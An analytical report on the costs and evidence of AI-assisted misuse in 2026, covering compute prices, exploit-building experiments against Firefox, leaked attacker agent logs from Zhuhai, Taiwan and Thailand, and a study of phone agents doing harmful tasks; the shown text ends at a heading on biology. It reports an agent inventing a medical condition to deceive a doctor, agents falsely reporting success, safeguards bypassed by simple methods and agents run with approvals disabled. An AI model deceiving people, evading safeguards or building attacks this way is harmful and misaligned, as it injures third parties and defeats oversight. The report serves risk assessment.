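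new input / reading speed + output / writing speed.

If output is at most 10.5% of the total, as the prices for GLM-5.2 suggest, generating it takes no more than 2.7 days at 45 tokens per second. If output is 2%, it takes about 12 hours. Processing the new input adds to this, and is slower on a desktop than on a data-centre chip. At 45 tokens per second, 26 days is therefore an upper bound, as long as most of the input is old text that the machine doesn't have to process again. If jyn's guess of that speed is too high, all these times grow in proportion.

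Once bought, one desktop can therefore work through a long task unattended in days, for little more than the price of electricity. If the smaller model is capable enough, that is sufficient for a hobbyist's coding project or for an attacker who has a single target and can wait.

A thousand such runs, at 2.7 days each, would keep one desktop busy for more than seven years. Finishing them in a week would take about 385 desktops, costing around $3.7 million in total. Through a provider, the same runs would cost $46,000 with GLM-5.2 or $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and could happen at the same time.

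Providers are so much cheaper partly because each time a server reads the model's parameters from memory, it can use them for many conversations at once, while a desktop has memory for only a few. Providers also keep their chips busy around the clock. Private hardware is therefore suited to a few slow jobs on a mid-sized model. The largest models, quick answers and large numbers of simultaneous agents all need data-centre chips, which most people can only rent from a company that can end their access.

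## What small budgets bought in two computer security experiments

Token and chip prices matter for misuse only if attackers can buy real capability with the money they have. Two hacking experiments show what small budgets can buy. In 2025, a Princeton-led team improved a small open-weight agent with less than $36 of computing. In October 2026, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

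### Eight GPU-hours at Princeton

Most tests of a model's hacking skill use a fixed agent, but an attacker can keep improving theirs. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which Alibaba has since replaced several times, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

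The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent receives a description and some files and must find a hidden piece of text. The main set came from a competition for high-school students. The team dropped 10 unsolvable puzzles and split the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

A builder can spend compute before using an agent, to make it better at a whole class of tasks, or during use, on the task at hand. The team tried five kinds of change:

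| Change | When the builder pays |
|---|---|
| Making several separate attempts | During use |
| Allowing more rounds in each attempt | During use |
| Having the model revise the task description after a failure | During use |
| Training the model on its own successful attempts | Before use |
| Having the model redesign the agent's workflow | Before use |

The team didn't let human experts or stronger models help the agent, because outside help would have made it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself.

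The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles, or about 21 of 36, on a single attempt. With 8 GPU-hours, that score could rise by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Revising the task description worked best, and it needed only one more model call per attempt than plain repetition.

The higher-scoring agent also had more attempts than the baseline agent. Much of its gain therefore came from cheap retries rather than greater skill. In addition, Wei and colleagues picked the best result for each kind of change after measuring many settings, but an attacker wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

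### Why extra attempts help so much

To measure the value of repetition, the team ran each puzzle 12 times and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, then for that puzzle

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

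Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts. For one attempt, pass@k is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. For five attempts, there are 792 ways to choose five of the 12, and 126 of them include only failures, so pass@k is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. The same agent's score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts it gets.

A benchmark's score is the average over its puzzles. A puzzle that the agent never solves contributes 0 however large *k* is, so repeated attempts help only on puzzles the agent sometimes solves. On all three puzzle sets the team used, each further attempt added less than the one before. Longer attempts also had diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating one command.

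Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can reliably tell whether one has worked. Hacking often makes this easy, since obtaining the hidden text shows that the attempt succeeded. Someone running many attempts can stop at the first success. Success is harder to check in bug fixing, because most of the wrong fixes described earlier had passed the tests that the agents chose to run. A successful attack can also pay well, so Wei and colleagues expect some attackers to find it worthwhile to spend far more than $36.

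The attacker must also be able to start again after a failure. Someone studying a program on their own computer can restore it each time, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. If only one attempt is possible, the chance of success for the agent in the example stays at 0.25.

An attacker can still prepare for such a target, but preparation usually costs more because it takes a practice set and repeated testing. In one trial, the model did better on the test puzzles after the team trained it on just 33 of its own successful attempts. Training for twice as long raised its first-attempt score on the practice puzzles but made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. The practice and test puzzles came from the same competition, and a real attacker would need an equally close imitation of the target to practice on.

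Wei and colleagues recommend that safety testers keep adding attempts and rounds until the score stops rising. This would measure attacks that allow retries more fairly, but would overstate the danger to a target that reacts to the attacker's first mistake.

### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

Epoch AI's experiment came much closer to real software than the high-school puzzles, which are a poor guide to it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a security fix appears in the published code before the release that delivers it to users. Security researchers call the time between the two the patch gap. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who works out what a fix repairs has learned of a flaw in the version that people are still using.

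*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results of a full report by six authors, which Epoch AI published on October 29. The researchers chose GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Barry's index of hacking ability, and meant the setup to resemble that of an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German trade-press account of the full report, the model received a copy of the Firefox version, a few simple tools, the information public on the day of release and one opening instruction. It then identified the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and planned the attack without further help.

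The goal was a web page that copies a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the data that keeps someone logged in to a website. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest successful one took about 12 hours.

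The model failed often. In one attempt, it turned a published fix into partial control of the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes and dropped several approaches before it found a combination that worked. This is the kind of persistence the Princeton study measured, on a much larger scale. Firefox is free to download, so a failed attempt on a private copy uses only compute and alerts nobody.

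On the most recent versions, every attack also needed the same unpublished second flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in each attempt, so the six successes are not independent evidence. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect the fix to make further attacks harder, so attacks on later versions may cost more than $1,000.

Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 using GLM-5.3 against Google's Chrome browser, but it did not succeed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked. The failure does show that a price measured on one program can be badly wrong for another.

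No provider, including Z.ai itself, blocked the work. The team had described the task as a security exercise, but its requests otherwise looked like those of a real attacker. Anthropic found the same weakness when it deliberately tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

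### What the $1,000 includes

The $1,000 covers only the model's tokens, at the provider's prices, after the setup is done. Epoch AI's total computing bill for the Firefox work exceeded $100,000, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the environment. The six attacks cost about $6,000 at $1,000 each, so at least $94,000 went on the work needed before an attack could be run at that price. Salaries were extra. The computing bill averaged about $17,000 for each of the six releases.

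An attacker wouldn't have to repeat all of this, since part of it was research. Much of the preparation is also a one-time cost. If someone spent $94,000 on preparation and then attacked a new release every week for a year at $1,000 each, the average cost per release would fall to about $2,800, provided later releases were no harder to attack.

Running the model on a rented server instead of through its provider wouldn't necessarily cost much more. At the chip prices given earlier, renting a server large enough for GLM-5.3 costs about $2,000 to $2,400 for 48 hours. This estimate assumes one server could work as fast as the provider did, which depends on how many agents ran at once.

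### Anthropic's test of 18 patches

Anthropic had run a similar test in June with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave only to selected organisations. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages. Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of them, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours.

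It would be a mistake to conclude that GLM-5.3, with six successes out of six, is the better model. The conditions differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| Target | One component, run on its own | The complete browser |
| Who found the relevant fixes | The researchers | The model |
| Limit | 3 million tokens per trial | 48 hours per attempt |
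| What counts as a success | An attack built from one given patch | An attack on a release, using any flaws |
| Successes | 8 of 18 patches | 6 of 6 releases |

Epoch AI's target was harder, because a real browser surrounds that component with further protections. But GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes in a release, while Mythos Preview had to work with the patch it was given. If, for example, a release contained five fixes and each had an independent 8/18 chance of being usable, the chance that at least one was usable would be 1 − (10/18)^5, or about 95%. A model that fails on most individual patches could therefore still succeed against nearly every release.

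GLM-5.3 probably also had far more tokens to use than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview got three trials to trigger each flaw and three more to turn the result into an attack, so it could use at most 18 million tokens per patch. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much to run as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests, $1,000 would buy over 2 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many.

Xiao and colleagues tested five other Claude models on the same patches, with the safeguards of the public models switched off. With three tries per patch, Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the 18 flaws, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview. Over 50 tries per patch, however, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on only one. These results suggest that someone who can check results cheaply can make up for Opus 4.8's lower reliability by running it more often. Three tries weren't enough to close the gap at the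 next stage, building a working attack, where Opus 4.8 succeeded on two flaws and Mythos Preview on eight.

Anthropic also published costs for a second test, on 21 flaws in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. Mythos Preview built complete attacks for eight of the flaws for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. These attacks give full control of a machine to someone who can already run programs on it, so they aren't equivalent to the Firefox attacks. But the costs are of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that a few thousand dollars was a realistic price for this kind of work in 2026.

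### The time left for defenders

Speed may matter more than price here, because a fix is useful to an attacker only until users have installed it. In Anthropic's sample, the median wait between a fix's publication and its release was 19 days. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla has since shortened the wait with a faster release cycle that began in September. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. A week is still much longer than the 12 to 48 hours GLM-5.3 took.

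Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian security press, in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, that Mozilla has seen its own signs that GLM-5.3 can make use of some fixes. Mozilla now withholds the tests that accompany a fix until the release, since a test can reveal how the flaw works. It also plans to publish fixes for different layers of protection at different times, so that an attacker who learns of one flaw would still have to find another on their own. Mozilla hasn't announced when this will start.

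Defenders use the same kind of tool. Since February, Mozilla has searched for bugs with frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. But attackers can study each fix. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's team worries most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

### Whether money replaced skill

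The experiment by Xiao and colleagues doesn't show that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into attacks "with no specialized expertise", as they conclude. Anthropic's researchers selected the patches, prepared versions of the software with and without each fix, and reused a harness and an automatic grader from earlier work with Mozilla. Outsiders also couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview at the time. Access isn't a problem for Epoch AI's result, since anyone can download GLM-5.3, but that result doesn't show that an operator needs no expertise either.

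Epoch AI's evidence on skill is better because the model got almost no guidance during the attack and had to find the fixes itself. No expert had to read the code or fix a failed approach, work that used to require scarce expertise. Still, the people who built the test environment knew how to make it realistic and could tell when it was faulty. A novice might spend the same $100,000 on an agent that attacks a badly configured copy of Firefox. An agent might be able to do the preparation too, but neither team tested that.

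The Princeton team's rule against outside help leaves a similar gap. The model improved itself, but researchers had decided what it should vary and had supplied the puzzles, the harness and the verifier. None of the three experiments gave beginners the model and a budget and compared their results with those of experts, which would be necessary to measure how much skill is still needed.

A working attack is also only one part of a crime. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker must still choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. These steps happen on other people's systems, where a mistake may raise an alarm or use up the only chance. The agent can no longer rely on the risk-free retries that kept its cost low on a private copy, so the $1,000 price is a poor guide to the cost of a whole operation.

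Expert preparation may not remain a barrier for long, because one capable person can build the software and share it with others, who then don't need to repeat the preparation. In November, Google reported finding an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate attacks from them, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

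## Attackers who assembled agents from public parts in 2026

In 2026 several attackers left their agents' files on unprotected servers, and security companies found and analysed them. These files are evidence of how well home-made agents cope with real targets, which experiments on private copies of software can't show. They also contain a good deal of information about who ran the operations, which parts they used and what they achieved.

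### A security researcher with DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China. The operator claims to be a security researcher who studies compiled programs. They already knew the field well enough to maintain a public tool that collects news of serious vulnerabilities from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts through the messaging app Telegram.

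The attack agent consisted mostly of public parts. The operator ran DeepSeek's model in Hermes, a free harness, added some custom instructions and a search tool, and sent the agent orders over Telegram. They didn't need hardware to run the model because they used DeepSeek's paid API. Unit 42 doesn't give the cost, but at DeepSeek's prices it was probably very low.

Unit 42 recovered the log of a May 7 session and found no human input after the first task. The agent began with a product that had a newly published flaw. It found 84 installations on the internet, one of them vulnerable, but the attack depended on a setting that this installation lacked. The agent gave up on the product, compared the reach of 10 product families and chose another target, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the version on roughly 40 and found three vulnerable ones. The attack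 code worked only on pages open to anyone, and the agent had found none and compromised nothing when the log ended.

The agent's judgement was uneven. It sensibly dropped a dead end, but it chose the second product partly because the attack code was popular on GitHub. It noticed the code's main requirement only after it had started probing targets.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, since only the targets' settings stopped it. The log is weak evidence for or against this. If the 100 systems were a random sample, as many as 3% of all the targets could still be exploitable, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. That would be about 750 of the 25,209, so a longer run might well have succeeded. Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes is harder to accept, because a person spending ten minutes on each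 system could check 100 in about 17 hours.

The operator did better by hand, taking data from three organisations, running commands on 11 systems and spending several days on a government body in Malaysia. These 14 confirmed successes are about 3% of the more than 460 targets that the operator and the agent tried between them. The two attacked different products, so their results aren't directly comparable.

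AI may also have helped with the manual work. The operator had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders where they developed their attack programs, and Unit 42 notes that these folders match the successful campaigns. Unit 42 found no Codex conversations, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much Codex contributed. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that its safety systems had flagged and disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign before Unit 42 got in touch.

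The operator used Claude Code much less, with 10 entries over three sessions, nearly all of them to check that the connection worked. Unit 42 thinks controls at the Western companies probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek, which it considers more permissive. There is some evidence of this for OpenAI but none for Claude, since the recovered entries contain no attack request that Claude could have refused. The operator had also already built their news tool on DeepSeek, which gave them another reason to choose it. Unit 42 doesn't report that DeepSeek refused anything or closed the account.

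### Four days in Taiwan's government systems

The most successful operation built on free harnesses targeted Taiwan. On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published an analysis of 1,395 files from an attack on an unnamed Asian government. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified the targeted agencies as Taiwanese, and that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a day later that it had detected AI-assisted attacks in July.

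According to Dream's findings, as summarised in Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026), the attackers' system attacked in 12 waves over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working at once. It broke into 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that 84 of the 85 accounts also gave access to other internal systems, because the government's shared login required no further proof of identity.

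Dream, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, said the agents were scanning a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Some press accounts count these organisations among the victims, but Dream's quoted statement does not describe a break-in.

Press coverage also mistook agents and harnesses for models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes eight open-source AI models, and CyberScoop also writes of open-source models. The eight were agents, and they may all have run on a single model. The two products Dream identified, Hermes and OpenClaw, are harnesses, and either can run on a closed or open-weight model. In the same TechRadar article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck points out that Dream's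 report does not identify the model. The Taiwan case is good evidence that free harnesses can support a serious intrusion, but it doesn't show whether the attackers needed a frontier model.

The operators had to design a good deal themselves. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that they added decision engines to the two free harnesses to coordinate the agents. The engines rated how likely each finding was to be real and how promising each sequence of steps looked, so that the agents worked on the best options first. Agents also held research sessions to look up techniques suited to the target's software, and the system repeatedly checked its own findings. SecureWorld reports that the system discarded seven false alarms, including a supposed database flaw that turned out to be a slow email server.

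The ranking system had predicted a 99% chance that the stolen accounts would open other systems, and 98.8% did. All the accounts went through the same login, so they were likely to succeed or fail together, and the result counts as only one correct prediction.

Dream's chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, told the press that such an operation used to need a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work, whereas this one took four days and used only public components. But CyberScoop quotes Dream as writing that a system that works at this level "takes more work than 'just' running a model", including careful adjustment to the task and to how the agents coordinate. The second statement fits the files better. The four days cover the attack but not the time somebody spent building and tuning the system, much as SERA's $2,000 left out the research behind it.

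People also disagree about how independent the agents were. In a CNN report, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center calls the attack the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The ministry investigated the attack and described a mixture of manual hacking and agents. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable operator must have chosen the target and set the objective. The ministry's account deserves the most weight because the ministry had access to the affected systems, while Dream had only the attackers' files.

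Those files are also limited as evidence. Agents often report success when they have failed, and this system's findings were checked by other agents in the same system. Taiwan confirmed the attack but did not say how many accounts or records were stolen. Hogue-Spears also found a contradiction in Dream's report. According to the summary, the attackers installed backdoors, but in the detailed account a login requirement blocked one. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so others can't easily determine which version is correct.

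Even if the account is accurate, the attack relied on familiar mistakes that the agents found, such as passwords that staff had based on their employee numbers, and involved no new vulnerability. The agents searched for unknown flaws only in two public sample projects, and nothing they found there led to a working attack on the live systems. This took much less skill than GLM-5.3 showed against Firefox, but it was enough because the targets were badly protected.

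### What the agent did in Thailand

A third case shows more clearly how an operator divides the work. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, the security company Hunt.io found three open folders on a server in Hong Kong. The folders contained 585 files from an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026) conclude in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* that the AI agent Hermes largely drove the attack, with its requests for human approval switched off.

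Five of the 585 files are logs of what the agent did. It examined a ministry machine for ways to gain more control of it, listed running services and programs, and searched folders of office documents and personnel records going back to 2012. In one log, it produced more output than the server could handle. These tasks are part of the surveying stage of an intrusion, which is slow and tedious for a person but requires little creativity.

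The rest of the material suggests an experienced operator. It includes a custom remote-control program in 62 Windows and Linux files, disguised as ordinary system processes, and several versions of scripts written for the ministry's internal data systems. The scripts contained stolen passwords and the internal addresses of specific machines. An AI may have written some of this code, but somebody had to decide what to build and give the AI details of the network.

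The logs don't establish that Hermes drove most of the attack, because they cover only one stage. Hunt.io could not tell how the attackers first got in, and getting in is often the hardest part. The attackers had reached several ministry systems, but Hunt.io found no sign that data had left the network. The operation was still under way when Hunt.io copied the files, so the final result is unknown.

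### The earlier campaign that used Claude

These attackers followed a pattern already seen with a frontier model. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had built its own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. According to TechNadu's article on the report, *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage*, the group, which Anthropic considers state-sponsored, targeted about 30 organisations and breached several. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the decisions at key points.

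The share of the work people did is a poor measure of how much they mattered, because choosing a target may take minutes and still determine whether the operation is worth anything. The results were mixed, and Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls the approach "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". The group used a frontier model but still had to build a framework. Its reported success rate doesn't look obviously better than that of others who later used free harnesses, though the targets differ too much for a real comparison.

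More importantly, Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service revealed the campaign. It adds that some independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. In the other cases, outsiders learned of the agents from files the attackers had left exposed.

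### Whether agents replace expertise

After the Taiwan disclosure, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that attackers no longer need highly skilled operators to get into an organisation. The operations described so far don't support this well, since each involved someone who could build attack software or a working system of agents. Stronger evidence comes from the research group OALABS, which studied one attacker through more than 1,000 agent sessions on a compromised server. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often typed only vague requests, and Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the attack code and collected the results.

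| Operation | Skill of the people | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai, recovered agent session | Security researcher | Hermes with DeepSeek | Nothing compromised |
| Zhuhai, manual work | The same person | Possibly some help from Codex | Data from 3 organisations, commands run on 11 systems |
| Taiwan | Able to design a system of cooperating agents | Hermes and OpenClaw, model unidentified | 85 accounts, over 2,500 records |
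| Thailand | Had custom malware and knowledge of the network | Hermes | Access to several systems, no sign of stolen data |
| Anthropic's 2025 case | State-sponsored group | Claude Code in a custom framework | Several breaches among about 30 targets |
| OALABS's case | Low | Claude Code and Codex | 14 companies breached |

The clearest example of an agent making up for an attacker's lack of skill thus ran on products from two leading labs. This might mean that a stronger model can compensate for a less skilled operator, while a weaker model needs an expert to guide it. One case can't establish that, and the 14 companies may just have been easy targets. If the explanation is right, restrictions on the best models would affect the least skilled attackers most.

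Check Point describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The record contains 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI ran, or about five commands per prompt. This saved the attacker a lot of labour, but they still gave an instruction every few steps, about 32 times per session. In the Zhuhai session, by contrast, the agent apparently carried on from a single task.

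The broadest evidence on skill comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which collected logs left behind by attackers' AI tools. Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. Novices got working programs with limited functions, which they could barely improve. The most skilled users built very effective attack platforms or steadily found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

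One of the novices wanted software to flood websites with traffic from hijacked devices, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The person knew little about programming and asked the model to explain basic steps. The model wrote a working first version, but when the person later asked for help fixing faults, it began treating the requests as suspicious and refusing them. The refusals came too late to prevent the tool from being built, but they made it harder to maintain because the person had to argue for each repair.

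Another attacker ran a bulk-mailing scheme with a database of tens of millions of records. Talos rates this person as intermediate to advanced at email operations but novice to intermediate at programming. AI did nearly all the programming, often after instructions as short as "u do it". It spent much of its time fixing faults its earlier changes had caused. A security signature on the messages failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the mail.

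This operator got further than the novice because they knew the business. When a report showed that 2,050 messages had gone out and exactly 2,050 had arrived, they recognised that the figure was implausible and had the AI look for the fault. An agent can supply the programming, but someone who doesn't know what a believable result looks like has trouble telling when the agent has failed. An attacker who steals a password can simply test whether it works, which may be why low-skilled attackers do better at stealing passwords than at running a complicated service.

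A third operator in the Talos logs, probably a French speaker, used AI to turn published attack code into a large system for harvesting passwords and access keys. Talos considers this person competent at running intrusions but not at discovering flaws. The system contained wrong labels, duplicated code and features that did not work as described, but sloppy work can be good enough for attacks on thousands of poorly protected sites. One folder held 3,048 files of source material from its targets.

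CloudSEK, another security company, found the same thing on a larger scale. It describes an attacker who ran Claude Code, Codex and two free harnesses, Hermes and pi, side by side and supervised them over Telegram. The attacker's files list more than 12,000 WordPress sites, or accounts on those sites, where the attacker had created a hidden administrator login.

Skilled groups can benefit from AI without having it carry out the attack. Uren discusses a report by the company Bitdefender on SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia and probably has links to China. The group maintains seven families of remote-control software, five of them previously unknown. Two are written in different programming languages but share a design, and Bitdefender suspects that AI produced both from one specification. That would let the group replace exposed tools faster. On this evidence,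 agents have lowered the skill needed for crude attacks on weak targets, but experts still benefit more from them.

### Which attackers come to light

Nearly all these records exist because somebody made a mistake. Dream found its files in an online archive, and Hunt.io and CloudSEK found open folders. In Zhuhai the mistake was the agent's. When asked over Telegram to share files, it opened the operator's entire home folder to the internet, including passwords for AI services, target lists and its own logs. The operator had been careful elsewhere, so handing work to an agent created a risk that manual work would not have.

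Attackers who keep their agents in isolated folders leave much less to find, so the sample probably underrepresents disciplined groups. Bitdefender could infer SilkParasite's use of AI only from traces in its malware, such as leftover test functions. This bias affects Talos's finding about skill less, because that finding compares people who were caught with one another. But the most skilled attackers could be doing far more with agents than anything in these files.

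The number of such attackers is also unknown. Hunt.io searched for folders with Hermes output and got 575 results. It treats these as evidence of attackers' activity, but Hermes is a popular general-purpose harness, and many of the folders may belong to careless hobbyists.

The companies that publish these cases also sell protection against them. Unit 42's report advertises Palo Alto Networks' products by name, Hunt.io's demonstrates its own search service, and Dream sells to governments while warning that governments "simply aren't ready". This gives them a reason to publish the most alarming cases and to stress autonomy over the human work behind it. The resulting bias runs in the opposite direction from the one caused by the absence of skilled groups from the record, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. Concrete details, such as the number of systems on which an attacker ran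 commands, are more trustworthy than the reports' general conclusions.

The record is also somewhat out of date. The Zhuhai session, the Taiwanese and Thai intrusions and the Mexican breaches all took place before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anyone who assembles the same free parts today can use a much stronger model with them.

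## Evidence beyond hacking, from phone agents to biology

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from programming and hacking, where an agent can often check whether an attempt worked and try again for the price of some tokens. Other kinds of misuse depend on things outside the computer. A scammer on social media needs accounts that the app doesn't block, and someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a laboratory.

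### Small models that operate phones

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks in real phone apps. A phone agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as tapping or typing, and receives the next screenshot, for up to 30 steps. Because it uses the same screens as a person, it can reach functions that an app offers only through those screens.

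The team, at Fudan University in China, wrote 144 tasks based on the country's laws and officially reported violations. The tasks included harassment, false rumours, fake reviews, scams and purchases of restricted goods. The instructions were in plain language, with no tricks to get around refusals. Five agents attempted 50 of the tasks on a physical phone. A person approved every action and stopped any final step that would have done harm, such as sending an abusive message.

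A stricter test covered all 144 tasks. The agent saw recorded screens one at a time and failed the task as soon as it departed from the recorded route, even if another route would have worked.

| Model | Success on a real phone | Refusals on a real phone | Success in the strict test | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (small) | 96% | 0% | 30% | 89 seconds |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (small) | 78% | 0% | 49% | 58 seconds |
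| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (small) | Not tested | Not tested | 33% | 44 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% | 40% | 320 seconds |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 27% | 272 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 34% | 229 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% | 6% | 204 seconds |

The three small models are open-weight, and their developers trained them specifically to operate screens. Two of them were faster than a person, who took 78 seconds per task on average. GUI-Owl and UI-TARS each fit on one consumer graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090. GUI-Owl's 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits each.

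The commercial models cost between 4 and 22 cents per task. These are probably upper limits, because each figure is the model's cost per step times 30, the maximum number of steps. Even 22 cents would hardly deter anyone, so the small models' main advantages are speed and having no provider that could refuse or close an account.

UI-TARS, the fastest model, is also the least proven. It was never run on the physical phone, and the strict test is a poor guide to how it would have done there, since AutoGLM-Phone scored only 30% on that test but 96% on the phone. On AndroidWorld, a set of ordinary phone tasks, UI-TARS completed 30%, compared with 61% for GUI-Owl and 72% for Seed-2.0-Pro. GUI-Owl's time of 58 seconds is therefore better evidence that misuse can be cheap.

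GPT-5.4's low score reflects refusals much more than lack of skill. But its refusals were unreliable. In separate demonstrations, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 all bought dangerous combinations of products without objecting. Claude invented a medical condition, unprompted, to get an online doctor to approve one purchase.

The small models could often tell that a task was harmful. When the researchers asked GUI-Owl to judge the tasks, it identified 69% as harmful, but it refused none when told to carry them out. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on screen tasks may have weakened the base model's safety training, or that refusals learned in conversation don't carry over to actions. A separate filter, using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, caught every harmful task and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, but someone running the agent at home would leave it out.

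### Whether the phone results show misuse at scale

Sun and colleagues conclude that small open-weight agents "may already meet the practical conditions for automated misuse at scale". All three small models meet the paper's conditions: a success rate above 27% in the strict test, a time per task at most four times a person's, and a negligible running cost.

At 58 seconds per task, one copy of GUI-Owl could attempt about 1,480 tasks a day and complete about 1,160 at its measured success rate. A person working eight hours at 78 seconds per task would complete about 370. If the agent could run all day without help, one graphics card and one phone could replace roughly three full-time workers.

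Sun and colleagues counted a bulk task, such as reporting a rival's posts many times, as successful after two relevant actions. They also reset the phone and the app by hand before each run. Because they stopped harmful messages and posts before these went out, the apps had little chance to block an account or limit its activity. They argue that apps have more trouble detecting automation on a phone than in a web browser, but they didn't measure how long an account could be used before an app blocked it.

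The agents were also weakest at some of the work where volume matters most, such as fake reviews and mass reporting. Those tasks involve longer menus, and AutoGLM-Phone completed only 14% of the tasks in that category. GUI-Owl completed 68% of the fraud tasks in the strict test, because many of them amount to sending an ordinary message.

The overall rates also include tasks that many other countries would not consider misuse. About 12% of the 144 tasks involved content that Chinese rules treat as socially divisive, such as showing off wealth or arguing against marriage. The study is good evidence that a small model on home hardware can carry out an individual scam or publish an abusive post. Whether it can do so thousands of times probably depends more on the supply of phones and accounts than on the model.

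### Open-weight models and dangerous biology

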